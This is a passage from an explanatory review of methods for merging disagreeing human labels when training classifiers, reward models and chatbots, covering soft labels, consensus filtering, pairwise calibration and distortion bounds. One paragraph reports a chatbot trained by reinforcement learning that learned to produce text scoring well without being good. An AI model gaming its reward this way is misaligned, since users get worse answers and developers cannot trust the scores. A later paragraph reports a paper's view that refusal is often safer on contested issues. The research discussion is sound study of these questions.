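| Half of the pairs, chosen at random | 2,768 | 81.4 |
| All pairs | 5,536 | 82.1 |

Selecting for agreement gave no significant advantage over a random selection of the same size, here or in four similar tests with smaller models. In another test, with only 554 pairs, a small Llama model did slightly worse with unanimous posts (51.2) than with random ones (54.3).

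These results weaken the case against full consensus, because the 1,661 unanimous posts were as useful as all 5,536. They suggest that consensus did badly in the study by Ali and colleagues mainly because it left so few examples. Evenly split votes were harmful on their own, which is unsurprising because the "majority" label for a three-to-three vote is arbitrary. But Wang and colleagues measured success against the majority label, so a model that had learned a minority's view of sexism would have scored lower. The task was also to classify posts, so the results may not apply to chatbots, which have to write responses.

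Agreement was more useful for deciding when the model should not answer. GPT-4o was 96.2% accurate when it labelled only the half of the test posts with the highest reliability scores, which combined the raters' agreement with two measures of the model's certainty. Its accuracy was 87.9% when the posts were selected by the model's confidence alone. But nobody has six human labels for a new post, and accuracy fell to 88.7% when agreement was predicted from the text. An ordinary fine-tuned version of GPT-4o reached 95.1% using only its own confidence. A developer can therefore send doubtful posts to a person without first building a model of disagreement.

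*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) has the cleanest comparison for reward models. Fang, Han and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the same datasets with either soft labels or majority labels. The table shows how often a model built on Llama 3.2 3B picked the better response in two standard benchmarks.

| Training data | Benchmark | Soft labels | Majority labels |
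|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% |

Soft labels did better than majority labels in three of the four comparisons, but the largest difference was in favour of majority labels. Soft labels also gave more accurate probabilities in three of the four. When the researchers used MultiPref reward models to pick the best of several responses, the two kinds of label did about equally well.

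The difference appeared when Fang and colleagues trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning. When the reward model was trained on majority labels, the chatbot's quality soon began to fall, as it learned to produce text that scored well without being good. They don't report the same rapid decline with soft labels. One likely reason is that majority labels create large score gaps between closely matched responses, which reinforcement learning exploits. *VPO* (2024) builds vote counts into DPO for a similar reason. However, Fang and colleagues used another reward model to judge the chatbot's quality, so their experiment gives little evidence about whose preferences the chatbot served.

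Some disagreement is also worth removing. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each MultiPref rater is and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. Compared with ordinary DPO on the same dataset, this raised Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of response quality, from 36.7% to 41.1%, and Mistral 7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. The test can't show whether the raters given less weight were careless or held unusual views.

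### Matching the split itself

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a direct measure of whether a model reflects how people divided, which none of the tests above provides. They train several reward models and, for each pair of responses, compare the share of models that score one response higher with the share of raters who preferred it. The error for the pair is the squared difference between the two shares.

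The vote for the lock-picking lesson was three to two, a share of 0.6. A single reward model has to rank one response higher, so if it favours the lesson, its share is 1 and its error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. With three equally weighted reward models, two of which favour the lesson, the share is 0.67 and the error is 0.004. Developers could train a chatbot on each reward model and let users choose a chatbot, or show users several answers side by side.

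Halpern and colleagues build such a set by training one reward model on the vote shares, then training each new one on the errors that remain. They don't need to know who the raters were. On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, sets of two to four models had a lower error on new prompts than any single model could, even one that always picked the majority's favourite. The gains tapered off at around six models.

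That comparison is a little unfair to single models. A Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels can correctly predict a 60% preference, but this measure counts only which response scored higher. The measure still makes sense if a developer intends to train a chatbot to maximise the score, since a strongly trained chatbot will tend to produce the higher-scoring response however small its lead. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found something similar in DPO. As training went on, the model increasingly favoured the majority's choices, while its scores for the minority's choices started below those of the rejected responses and fell further behind.

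Halpern and colleagues say that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population's preferences. They also prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme preferences with a limited loss of accuracy. But "extreme" here means far from what most people prefer, so removing these models could also exclude the views of a minority that recognises a harm others miss.

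### How far pooled comparisons can fall short of average welfare

A developer may care less about representing each group than about maximizing users' average benefit. Keeping every vote doesn't guarantee a good result, as the college admissions chatbot showed. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss by dividing the best achievable average benefit by the average benefit of the trained model. They call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. A distortion of 2 means that the average benefit could be as little as half of the best achievable.

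In their model, each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each response and chooses between two responses by a Bradley-Terry rule of their own:

$$P(\text{user prefers A}) = \sigma\big(b\,(u_A - u_B)\big)$$

Here *u* is the user's benefit and *b* measures how consistently people choose what benefits them more. With *b* at 5, someone who gains 0.2 more from A chooses it 73% of the time, and someone who gains 1 more chooses it 99% of the time. Making the extra gain five times as large therefore raises the probability by only about a third.

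For example, three-quarters of users might get a benefit of 0.2 from joke A and none from joke B, while the other quarter find A offensive and get a benefit of 0 from A and 1 from B. If the first group picks A in 73% of comparisons and the second in 1%, A wins about 55% overall (0.75 × 73% + 0.25 × 1%). A chatbot trained to produce the winner gives users an average benefit of 0.15, while joke B would have given them 0.25, or 1.67 times as much.

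Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

For *b* = 5 this is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get 39% of the best possible average. Nash learning from human feedback comes close to this limit. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in head-to-head votes. When *b* is large, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about twice the limit, even if training can move the model anywhere. If training must keep the model close to its starting point, as it normally does, their distortion can grow exponentially with *b* or have no upper bound, depending on how the developer chooses the pairs.

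These are worst cases from a mathematical model, and real chatbots may come much closer to the best average. But the proofs help explain why averaging succeeded. A five-point rating records some of the intensity that a choice between two responses doesn't record, and averaging lets that intensity affect the label before DPO turns it into a comparison.

The choice of pairs can matter even with unlimited data. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), raising the probability of sampling a third response from 2% to 4% reversed DPO's ranking of the other two. So a fair test of merging methods should keep both the number and mix of pairs fixed. Keeping only pairs with full consensus changes both, because it removes the pairs people disagree on.

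### Learning the spread of public opinion

Sometimes a developer wants a model to learn how opinion is split. In one survey question, 53.8% of Americans called more education spending a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, and the rest rated it lower. A majority label would discard the answers of nearly half the public.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B to reproduce such splits. The training data came from 1,506 multiple-choice questions on politics, religion and culture, with the public's answer shares as soft labels. Jo measured the result by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of the model's probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the public's answers.

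| Model | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 |
| Before training, with one adjustment to its confidence for all questions | 0.17 |
| After training, on new questions | 0.13 |
| Before training, with the best adjustment for each question | 0.11 |

The adjustment in the last row requires the true answers, so nobody could use it to predict opinion on a new question. The trained model performed nearly as well without those answers.

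Training on one topic also improved the model's match on nearly every other topic, with the largest gains between related subjects. For example, training on questions about COVID-19 or politics helped the model predict how far people trust institutions. A developer might therefore not need a survey on every subject. However, all of these questions came from similar American surveys, and safety ratings may not transfer as well.

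As a side effect, the training made the model less accurate on most of the general knowledge topics sampled. In a second experiment, Jo trained it on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess what 100 people said. Its general knowledge improved, but it left about a third of its short stories unfinished and wrote jokes without punchlines ("Why did the scarecrow win an award?"). A model of this size is easy to disrupt, and a larger one might be less affected. Still, it would be safer to keep a model that estimates public opinion separate from the chatbot that talks to users.

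### Choosing a method for the purpose

No way of merging labels was best in all of these studies, partly because they measured different things. A developer should first decide what the label is for. The table gives the choice that the evidence and arguments best support for each purpose.

| Purpose | Example | Suitable way of merging | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed safety rule | Does this response help someone to build a weapon? | Have an expert settle split votes by the written rule. Majority vote is a cheaper substitute if each item has enough raters to avoid ties. | A gap in the rule can look like a rater's mistake, so someone should read the split votes before discarding them. |
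| Contested judgement | Is this joke about religion offensive? | Collect graded ratings and store each one with a code for the rater. Train on soft labels, or on averages if the method needs one label per item. | Pooled ratings can still hide a small group's objections, and the developer must still decide how the chatbot should respond. |
| Estimate of public opinion | What share of adults think a chatbot should teach lock-picking? | Keep the full spread of answers from a representative sample. | The estimate describes what people think, which may be a poor guide to what a chatbot should do. |
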